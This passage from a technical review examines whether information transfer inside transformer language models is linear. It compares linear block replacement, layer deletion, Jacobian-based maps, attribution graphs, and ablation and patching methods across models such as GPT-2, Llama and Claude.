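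Both studies tested Pythia-160m, so their results for that model can be compared. For block 2, Whipp found that perplexity rose by 56 points, and Balogh's percentage converts to a rise of about 53. For block 0, Whipp found a rise of 52 points, but Balogh's percentage converts to only about 8. The studies used different fitting procedures and different samples, and the disagreement suggests that the increase from a replacement can depend heavily on such choices. Both papers are single-author preprints, and their largest models have 1.1 and 2.8 billion parameters.

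### Why variance explained and loss disagree

In llama-160m, the linear map for block 0 explains 96% of the variance, but using it raises perplexity by 76 points from a base of 41. In GPT-2 small, the map for block 0 explains only 79% of the variance, and using it raises perplexity by 2.6 points.

One reason is that R² gives more weight to outputs that vary more. Transformers tend to have a few outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger than the rest. If one output carries 99% of a block's variance and the map predicts it perfectly, R² is at least 0.99 even if the map gets every other output wrong. Something close to this happens in GPT-2's block 2. Its overall R² is 0.996, but when Whipp scored each of the 768 outputs separately, the median was 0.16, and a map with a single output direction did almost as well as the full one. By contrast, block 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower overall R²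 (0.92) but a median of 0.89, so it is close to linear across most of its outputs.

Later components may depend on directions that vary little and so count little toward R², just as V2's activity followed V1 directions other than those that varied most. When Whipp added his 16 products to the linear map for llama's block 0, R² rose by only 0.002, but the increase in perplexity from using the map shrank from 76 points to 43.

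Rare inputs are another reason. When Balogh linearised the block in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median rise in loss per token was a negligible 0.003 nats. But for the worst 5% of tokens, the loss rose by at least 0.45 nats, enough to cut the probability of the correct token by more than a third. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a similar long tail of errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B, and suggest that rare features on a few tokens strongly affect what the model does.

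Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinear computation depends on context and not on the token. He first thought that function words such as "the" needed the nonlinearity, but his data did not support this. He listed 221 tokens whose loss rose most without the nonlinearity on one set of Wikipedia articles and checked them on others. Of the 149 that appeared again, only 47 still qualified, and the correlation between the old and new increases in loss was 0.04.

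The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Balogh trained classifiers to predict which tokens needed the full block, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the last layer, a classifier that saw only the context scored 0.605 and one that saw only the token's embedding scored 0.567. Context did slightly better, but neither predicts much. The list of tokens is also a noisy test, because some of the averages came from as few as ten occurrences and a handful of occurrences account for most of the error the linear map adds. The evidence does show that nobody can tell from a fixed list of tokens where a linear map will fail.

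Redundancy has the opposite effect and makes a bad fit look harmless. In TinyLlama-1.1B, Whipp's linear maps for two blocks explained only 4–7% of the variance, yet replacing either block raised perplexity by just 3 to 5 points from a base of 20. A map that explains so little is not much better than a constant. The likeliest explanation is that the model can do without most of what either block contributes on this text. (The poor fit may itself be partly due to too little data, since the maps predicted the typical output worse than its average did.)

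### The cost of deleting the block

The performance lost by replacing a block with a linear map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much is lost by deleting the block. Suppose the linear map raises perplexity by 1.6%. If deleting the block raises it by 2%, the map reproduces only a fifth of the block's work, and the block contributed little to begin with. If deleting the block raises perplexity by 50%, the map reproduces 97% of its work. Neither Whipp nor Balogh reports the effect of deleting the block.

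Other researchers have deleted whole layers and often found little damage. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed 31 layers of Llama-2 7B one at a time, and for 21 of them perplexity rose by less than half a point. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy on a multiple-choice exam until about half of the layers were gone, then dropped to chance. Given these results, we would expect linearising one middle block to do little damage even if the linear map contributed nothing.

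Removing feed-forward blocks seems to hurt performance more than removing attention layers, though. *ShortGPT* (2024) reports that deleting the attention from the last layer of Llama-2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, while deleting the feed-forward block raised it to 12.35. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), skipping a third of the attention layers in Llama-2 reduced performance by 1.8%, compared with 13.1% for a third of the feed-forward blocks. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites a similar result for Mistral-7B, whose average accuracy fell from 0.703 to 0.697 without eight attention layers and to 0.534 without eight feed-forward blocks. So Balogh's maps may well contribute to performance in some layers, but measuring how much would require deleting the same blocks.

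### Attention layers and larger models

Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) make that comparison in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, mainly for attention layers and in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to make models faster, so they calculated the best-fitting linear map from each attention layer's input to its output, then replaced the layers that seemed easiest to predict with their maps, without further training. The scores below are average accuracies over eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where guessing would score about 34. The last column is the share of the accuracy lost by deletion that the linear maps restored.

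| Model | Part replaced | Original | Deleted | Linear maps | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32 of 80 attention layers | 76.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 | all of 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48 of 80 attention layers | 76.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54 of 80 attention layers | 76.0 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 attention layers | 70.2 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 49% |
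| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 attention layers | 70.2 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 whole layers | 70.2 | 40.2 | 59.3 | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 32 whole layers | 70.2 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 23% |

In the first row, linear maps replace 32 attention layers of a 70-billion-parameter model without any loss, but deleting layers outright lowers the score by only 0.3 points. The result is therefore weak evidence of linearity, because the model hardly needs those layers for these benchmarks. The maps make a clear difference only when deletion does serious damage, and then they usually restore between a quarter and two thirds of the lost accuracy. These shares are approximate because the two methods choose which layers to remove by different rules, so some of the gain may come from choosing better layers.

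These results are also hard to read as evidence about transfer, because an attention layer moves information between token positions and the linear map doesn't. The map computes the output at each position from the stream vector at that same position. In the Mary sentence, a map applied at "to" could use the name "Mary" from the start of the sentence only if an earlier layer had already moved it to that position. When such a map works as well as the original layer, the benchmark probably didn't require that layer to move information.

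In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) replaced consecutive whole layers with one linear map, which also works on each position separately. They removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3 8B and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks and perplexity on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts a word that depends on the wider passage.

| Llama 3 8B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
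|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 3.1 |
| Layers deleted | 0.58 | 2,217 |
| Replaced by a least-squares map | 0.63 | 20.2 |

The map restores about 40% of the accuracy lost to deletion. It also reverses about 70% of the increase in loss on LAMBADA, but the typical probability of the correct word is still less than a sixth of its value before deletion. The result also depends on the text used to fit the map. When the map was fitted on ordinary web pages instead of instructions and answers, accuracy fell to 0.56, lower than with no map, and perplexity rose to 26.7.

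## Is the route between layers linear once the context is fixed?

A map that replaces several layers of Llama 3 8B has to work for every input, and the best ones restored only part of what the layers did. A route between two layers could still be linear for one input at a time, with a different matrix for each input. One can calculate that matrix either by taking the derivative of the route at that input, or by freezing the gates at their values for that input and keeping the linear map that remains.

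### Taking the derivative or freezing the gates

The function y = x² can be treated as a gate x multiplying a signal x. Freezing the gate at x = 3 gives the map 3x, while the tangent to the curve at that point is 6x − 9.

| x | True value | Frozen map, 3x | Tangent, 6x − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 15 |

The tangent predicts small changes much better because it includes the change in the gate. But it needs an offset of −9, which can't be attributed to any part of the input. The frozen map has no offset, so if the signal is a sum of contributions from several sources, the map divides the whole output among them. Derivatives are therefore the natural choice for predicting the effect of a small change, as in attribution patching, and frozen gates are convenient for working out where an output came from.

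Freezing can also exaggerate an effect. Dividing a positive number x by its own size always gives 1. If the divisor is frozen at x = 4, the operation becomes x/4, which gives 1.25 instead of 1 at x = 5. The derivative of the original operation is zero, which correctly reflects that changing x has no effect. Normalisation in a transformer does something similar to the length of the whole stream vector.

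The frozen map also depends on which quantity the analyst treats as the gate. Suppose a unit multiplies two readings of the stream, 2 and 5, and outputs 10. Freezing either reading attributes the whole output to the other. Many current models have feed-forward blocks that multiply pairs of readings, so analysts of those models have to make this choice.

### Writing a whole model as one linear map

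Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze every gate in a language model at once. For a given prompt, he held three things constant: the normalisation factors, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each activation function. In Llama 3's feed-forward blocks, which multiply two readings, he froze the one that had already passed through the nonlinear function. What remains is a matrix for each input token:

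$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the starting vector of token i, y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token, and $J_i^+$ is the matrix for token i, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt. The sum reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand at lower numerical precision. Golden found this in several families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

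When he multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the input, the result did not match the output because it left out the offset. Similarly, the slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, but 6 times 3 is 18, not 9. If a network has only ReLU units and no constant offsets, however, each of its linear pieces passes through the origin, so the ordinary Jacobian times the input gives the exact output.

The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because for any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x \rVert^2$ turns x into y. Finding a matrix that works for one input is therefore no evidence about a model. Golden's matrices are more useful because they come from the model's weights and gates, but their exactness follows from the algebra and would also hold for a model with random weights. He says that the match holds only at the exact input, and that the matrices would be extremely different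 for a nearby input.

The matrices can still help with interpretation. Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" after "The bridge out of Marin is the". When Golden decomposed the matrices for this prompt, a few directions had most of the gain. They corresponded to tokens such as "most" and "one" on the output side and "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side. He concludes that the model operates in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. That may be right, but the rank of a frozen matrix describes what it would do to other inputs if the gates stayed the same, and they would change.

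### One map for each relation

A more demanding test is whether a map works on inputs that played no part in calculating it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, kept the wording of a prompt fixed and changed only its subject. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Their source was the stream vector s at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer. Their target was the stream vector o at the end of the prompt in the last layer. They calculated the tangent of this route for eight subjects and averaged the results:

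$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \text{mean}_i\, J_i, \qquad b = \text{mean}_i \left[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

F is the function the model uses to get from s to o, and $J_i$ is its Jacobian for subject i. The constant β is greater than 1 because W underestimated how far o moves when the subject changes, which Hernandez and colleagues link to normalisation.

They did this for 47 relations, including facts ("plays the instrument"), common sense (the colour of a banana) and word forms. For each relation, they counted how often the map's top token matched the model's on new subjects that the model had answered correctly. In 48% of the relations, the map matched the model for most subjects. On average, it did better than both a linear regression trained on the same number of examples and adding a fixed vector to s.

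Linear methods failed badly on other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of its answers. The methods did worst mostly on relations whose answers are the names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

The successful maps also predicted the effects of interventions. To change the model's output for Miles Davis's instrument from "trumpet" to "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to find the change in s that should produce this result, then applied it. For selected relations, this worked about as well as inserting the vector of a real guitarist. For almost all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's ordinary answers.

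For some relations, the map works only over part of the network. For "plays the sport of", it worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. When the researchers removed the relation's wording, so that the sport came straight after the athlete's name, the map continued to work in the later layers. The researchers suspect that late layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word.

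A map can also recover a fact that the model doesn't output. When GPT-J was asked for England's capital after a prompt repeated "The capital city of England is Oslo", it almost always output "Oslo". Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, its top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time. The relation's map, applied at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

This is much better evidence of linearity than Golden's exact match, because the same matrix had to work for many subjects and could have failed. But the test is lenient. Only the first token of the answer has to match, and picking the top token is a nonlinear step that can hide large errors in the predicted vector.

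### Where the nonlinear work happens

A linear map may match the model more often for some relations than for others because of what the model has already computed about the subject. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OLMo-3-7B. The map for a country's capital matched the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for a person's father matched it 7.5% of the time.

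They then tried to predict these scores without using the relation. They averaged Jacobians for the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" over other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. They applied the average to each subject and recorded how highly it ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked. The correlation barely changed when they controlled for how common the answer words were.

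The exceptions were mostly related to the number of possible answers. A name's gender was easy to decode, although no name is "known for" it, because there are only two answers. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Fathers, mothers and chief executives, who are different for almost every subject, were harder to decode than the neutral prompt predicted. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored the maps on, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

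They conclude that linear decodability depends largely on the subject's representation and less on the relation. If so, the route appears linear when earlier layers have already looked up the answer and stored it at the subject's position. This fits a control in the original study, where maps that started from the subject's embedding did much worse than maps that started from an intermediate layer. The nonlinear lookup happens before the point that Hernandez and colleagues chose as their source, so the same transfer would be nonlinear if it were measured from the embedding.

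### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average the Jacobian over much more than one relation. For each layer ℓ they calculate a single matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The vector $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. The average covers 1,000 prompts and all such pairs of positions. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per vocabulary token. A small push along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "rugby" now or later.

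The J-space is the set of vectors that can be made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. It is not an ordinary subspace. There are more tokens than stream dimensions, so all the directions together may span the whole stream, and the J-space is restricted by allowing only a few at once.

The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the stream, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's full vector for each concept into its J-space component, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components of two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five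 outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders with changes of the same size.

This resembles the V1 recordings, where activity along a few directions predicted V2 activity and most of the variance was not shared with V2. The comparison is limited, though, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on output tokens. As they acknowledge, we would expect such directions to have some advantage in a test of verbal report.

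The J-space is built from linear maps between layers, but it doesn't require the layers to be linear, since any smooth route has an average derivative. Averaging can also hide a dependence completely, just as the best line through x² is flat over a range centred on zero. A signal that raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it in the other half could therefore contribute nothing to $J_\ell$.

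### Attribution graphs

Averages don't show what happened on a particular prompt. Tracing that step by step requires following the computation through the feed-forward blocks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an interpretable feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They substitute transcoders for feed-forward blocks. A transcoder learns to reproduce a block's output with only a few of its own units, called features, active at a time. People can often describe what a feature responds to.

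Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affected one another and the output on one prompt. In their version, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and every later one. They build the graph in three steps:

1. Replace all the feed-forward blocks with transcoder features.
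2. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model on that prompt.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true output of the block.

After these steps, the new model's activations and output match the original's exactly on that prompt. The only nonlinearity left is in the features themselves. Each one outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the input on. The links between features are exactly linear. The weight of the link from source feature s to target feature t is

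$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} e_t^\top J_{\ell}\, d_{s,\ell}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and $e_t$ is the vector the target uses to read the stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries a write at layer ℓ and the source's position to the target's layer and position. It includes the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but leaves out the feed-forward blocks, whose work now appears as features in the graph. If there were no heads or normalisation on the way, $J_\ell$ would change nothing, and the formula would reduce to the virtual weights between two neurons, multiplied by the source's activation.

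Suppose a feature with an activation of 8 reaches a target only through one head, which gives the feature's position an attention weight of 0.5. If the head's fixed matrix turns one unit of the feature into 0.4 units along the direction the target reads, the link has a weight of 8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6 (ignoring normalisation). On another prompt, with the same activation but an attention weight of 0.25, the link's weight would be 0.8. The total input to the target is the sum of its links, including those from error terms.

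One of the graphs shows how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position in the acronym, and these features support features for the whole acronym.

The earlier *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also made the links strictly linear for the feed-forward blocks and the copying part of attention in GPT-2 small. It applied the method to the Mary task, induction and bracket matching.

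### What the error terms leave out

The exact match depends on the error terms. With neither the error terms nor the frozen gates, the transcoders for the 18-layer model matched its top token on only half of the test prompts. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model.

An error term has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that somebody had disguised with scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes in the graph at the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

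The graphs also omit inactive features by default. If one feature keeps another below its threshold, the suppressed feature doesn't appear, even when its inactivity explains the answer. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain a confident mistake about a person, an analyst has to know what switched these features off.

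A graph with small errors may still describe a different mechanism from the model's. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the original model and in the frozen one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the effects diverged especially badly, and the researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause. That would fit the x/4 example, since a frozen factor can't shrink a signal when the stream grows.

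The graphs were more successful at ranking links. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in a graph with the effect of removing the source feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs therefore show reasonably well which links matter, but they poorly predict what a large change will do many layers later.

### Explaining where the heads attend

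A more basic problem is that graphs with frozen attention weights don't show why a head attends to a particular word. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it omits what made any head attend to that word, which is the whole induction mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this one.

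Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing explanation. If each stream vector is a sum of features, a head's attention score splits into a sum over pairs of them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\, (u_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n)$$

Here $a_m$ and $u_m$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, and $b_n$ and $v_n$ are those of a feature at the attended position. Further terms cover offsets and reconstruction errors. Franco and Crovella divide the same score among components and directions. Kamath and colleagues divide it among features that people can describe, and also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph.

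In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the heads' computation of where to attend. The model stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This required removing the features in roughly 3–10% of all the heads. When the attention of the other heads was held fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, so other heads normally compensate for the removal.

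*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes another way to split attention scores into contributions from features, and measures how much of each score the features leave unexplained. The method relies on a score being linear in the query once the key is fixed.

The softmax remains a difficulty. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at each position but have no automatic way to find the ones that kept a head from attending elsewhere. To separate the heads' contributions, they also replaced the transcoders used in the earlier graphs with features of the residual stream at each layer, so the links through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear. They warn that these links may be specific to the prompt.

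### Does freezing the gates hide the computation?

Freezing a gate can make a conjunction look like copying. Suppose the target is ab, where a and b are each 0 or 1, and an analyst treats a as the gate. On the input (1,1), the gate is frozen at 1, so the frozen map passes b through unchanged. A graph for that input would show b contributing 1 and a contributing nothing, even though the output would be 0 if a were 0.

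Something similar seems to happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features these heads read at "banana" vary somewhat between the two questions, but not in a way that would explain the different answers. The comparison takes place in the attention scores, so a graph with frozen attention leaves it out.

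Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing because it lets an analyst first explain what the model does given where its heads attend, and then explain why they attend there. This is useful in the Mary task, where treating the whole route as a single nonlinear function would hide that the name-movers copy with a fixed matrix.

The defence is convincing as a method, but it doesn't show that the transfer is linear. Any standard transformer is linear between its features or its inputs once its gates are frozen, so finding this in a particular model adds no new evidence. It is more informative to test how far a map still works when the input changes. For GPT-J, one map per relation worked for most subjects in about half of the relations. In Golden's experiments, the matrices changed with every prompt.

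The separation is also harder to maintain when the same source affects both the gate and the content. The word "Sally" supplies the name that the heads copy, and it also carries features that make them attend to it. Kamath and colleagues separated these roles by changing the features only in the attention scores. Deleting the features from the stream would have changed both the scores and the copied content, so the result would not have shown which change mattered.

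## What do ablation and patching reveal about a connection?

Fitted maps and frozen gates describe what a connection would do if parts of it stayed constant. Ablation and patching instead change a value in a running model and let later components respond, including gates. They therefore measure what the connection does in practice, whether or not it is linear. The result depends on the replacement value and on how much of the model the researcher lets respond.

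### Four ways to remove a component's output

Suppose a head writes a single number m, which is 4 if the repeated name came first in the sentence and 6 if it came second, and the two cases are equally common. One later component reads m − 5, so it receives −1 or 1. Another reads (m − 5)², which is always 1, so it gets no information about the sentence from this head. An ablation replaces m with a value that is supposed to carry no information, and researchers have used four kinds of replacement.

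| Ablation | Value of m | First reader gets | Second reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | −1 or 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 25 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 at random | −1 or 1 at random | 1 |
| Optimal | the least harmful constant | 0 (if m = 5) | 1 (if m = 4 or 6) |

Zero ablation assumes that a component outputs zero when it has no information to pass on. This head's output is never near zero, so replacing it with zero gives the first reader a signal for "first" that is five times the normal strength.

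Mean ablation is based on the assumption that only variation around the average carries information. It keeps the constant part of the output, which later components may depend on, but the average may be a value that the component never produces. In this example, mean ablation changes the second reader's input, even though that reader was receiving no information about the sentence.

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input, chosen at random, so the value is always one that the component can produce. But the first reader now gets the wrong position half the time. The method therefore treats a random message as equivalent to no message, although a model may do worse with false information than with none.

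Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance. This treats anything a constant can supply as not being information about the input. The best constant depends on how the researcher measures performance, and if both components that read the output matter to that measure, no single constant is right for both.

An ablation also tests all of a component's outgoing links at once. A small effect doesn't show that the links are unused, because other components may take over, as happens when the name-movers are ablated. A large effect may partly come from the replacement value itself.

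### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from an input the researcher chooses, so it can test for a particular piece of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) traces the method to 2020 work by Vig, Geiger and their colleagues and illustrates it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

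The usual names for the two inputs are clean and corrupted. Noising patches a corrupted value into the clean run and tests whether the model needs the component's clean value. Denoising patches a clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer. (They can disagree, because a component's effect may depend on the state of the others.) A common score for denoising is

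$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where m is now any measure of the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If m is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the component has restored half of the difference.

A patch can only reveal information that differs between the two inputs. If the corrupted sentence has the same two names in the opposite order, a patch can show which heads carry the names' positions, but a head that only marks that a name is present will seem to do nothing.

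The choice of corrupted sentence strongly affects which heads look important. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked GPT-2 small's heads on the Mary task by noising and again by denoising. The two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the names, but at only 0.509 when it used three distinct names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15. They also cite earlier studies in which the scores of whole circuits varied greatly with the ablation method.

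Ablation and patching can also point to different layers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers and has three heads in each layer. On a task where the answer was a × b + c, ablating head 2 did the most damage in layer 0, where it did about five times as much as ablating head 0 or head 1 did in any layer. Patching in head 2's clean output restored the most in layer 6, and by that measure the three heads were about equally important.

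Ablation and patching can disagree about a head because ablation removes everything the head contributes, including what is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, while patching only restores what the corruption changed. On a second task, patching clean values into some late heads moved the output further from the clean answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two runs had diverged by those layers, so a clean value no longer fitted the rest of the corrupted run. They tested only two artificial datasets, but the results are a reason not to treat either method as a general measure of importance.

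### Path patching on the Mary task

Patching a head's output changes the input to every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of the Mary task, changes only what one source sends to one target. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, which is to record what the source sends to the target on the corrupted input, then substitute only that in an otherwise clean run.

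Suppose the source is the S-inhibition head 8.6 and the target is the query of the name-mover head 9.9. The clean sentence is the usual one, with "John" repeated, and the corrupted sentence has three different names.

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and store head 8.6's output at the final word, "to".
3. Run the clean sentence again with head 8.6's corrupted output in place of its clean one, holding every other head at its clean output. Store the query that head 9.9 computes at "to".
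4. Run the clean sentence once more, changing only head 9.9's query to the stored one. Let everything after head 9.9 respond, and measure the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

The third step removes head 8.6's signal about the repeated name's position from head 9.9's query. If head 9.9 depends on that signal, it attends less to "Mary" and more to "John" in the fourth step, and the logit difference falls. To test key or value composition, a researcher would store and replace head 9.9's keys or values instead.

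The third step also determines what counts as a direct link. Wang and colleagues let feed-forward blocks between the two heads, such as the one in layer 8, recompute their outputs, so the stored query includes anything that block computed from the altered signal. If the block is also held at its clean output, the change can only travel along the residual stream. Apart from normalisation, the change in the query is then the virtual weights multiplied by the change in what head 8.6 computed.

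Running both versions would directly test whether a transfer is linear or involves computation, because the difference between the two stored queries is the part that passed through the block. The comparison has to use the stored queries rather than the final logits, because head 9.9's softmax and everything after it can add their own nonlinearity.

### Attribution patching

An exact patch takes a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive for a model with thousands of heads or millions of neurons. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces those runs with a linear estimate:

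$$\text{effect} \approx (u_{\text{corrupted}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial u}$$

Here u is a component's activation, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. The estimate uses the true derivative, so it includes the effect of small changes in the gates, which a frozen-gate map omits.

The estimate fails when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all the weight is on one token. Suppose a name-mover head gives "Mary" a score of 8 and "John" a score of 0, so the weight on "Mary" is 0.9997. If a patch lowers Mary's score by 10, her weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.880. But the slope of the softmax at the starting point is only 0.000335, so the estimated drop is 0.003, and the link would look negligible even though the head depends on it.

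There are several ways to correct this:

- Recompute the softmax exactly for the new scores, and use the gradient only for what comes after it. In the example, this gives the correct change in the weight.
- Take the gradient halfway between the two activations. This is exact for a quadratic function, but here it gives 0.45, about half the true drop.
- Average the gradient over many points between the two activations, a technique related to integrated gradients. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate is 0.884.

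Cancellation causes a different kind of error. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2.0 along one route and lowers it by 1.9 along another, so its true effect is 0.1. If the linear estimate for the second route is 10% too small, the estimated total is 0.29, almost three times the true value. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time helps reveal such heads, because the two routes no longer cancel in every estimate.

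If an estimate agrees with the exact patch, that is some evidence that the output responds linearly to the component between the original and patched activations, but weak evidence about anything beyond them. For example, the function x − x² + x³ has a slope of 1 at 0. A linear estimate from that slope gives a rise of 1 between 0 and 1, which is exactly right. Between 0 and 2, it gives a rise of 2, but the function rises by 6.

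A match between the linear estimate and the measured effect of a patch also doesn't rule out a conjunction. The product ab is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so the estimates for patching a and b separately are both exact. A mismatch is easier to interpret because it means something between the component and the measured output is nonlinear, although it doesn't show where.

### Patching a subspace

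If a communication subspace carries the information in a link, patching that subspace should transfer the information and leave the rest of the activation alone. For one direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the patched activation is

$$u_{\text{patched}} = u_{\text{target}} + \left[(u_{\text{source}} - u_{\text{target}}) \cdot v\right] v$$

In this formula, "source" is the input that the patch copies from, and "target" is the input that it copies into. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model does not use the subspace.

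Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Coordinate a varies with the input, but no later component uses it. Coordinate b determines the output but is 0 on every input. Suppose we then patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, from an input with a = 1 into an input with a = −1. The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along v is (1, 1), so the patch moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and changes the output from 0 to 1.

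Patching a or b alone has no effect, because nothing downstream uses a and b has the same value for both inputs. The diagonal patch works by using the variation in a to change b, which never changes in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like a "disconnected" and one like b "dormant".

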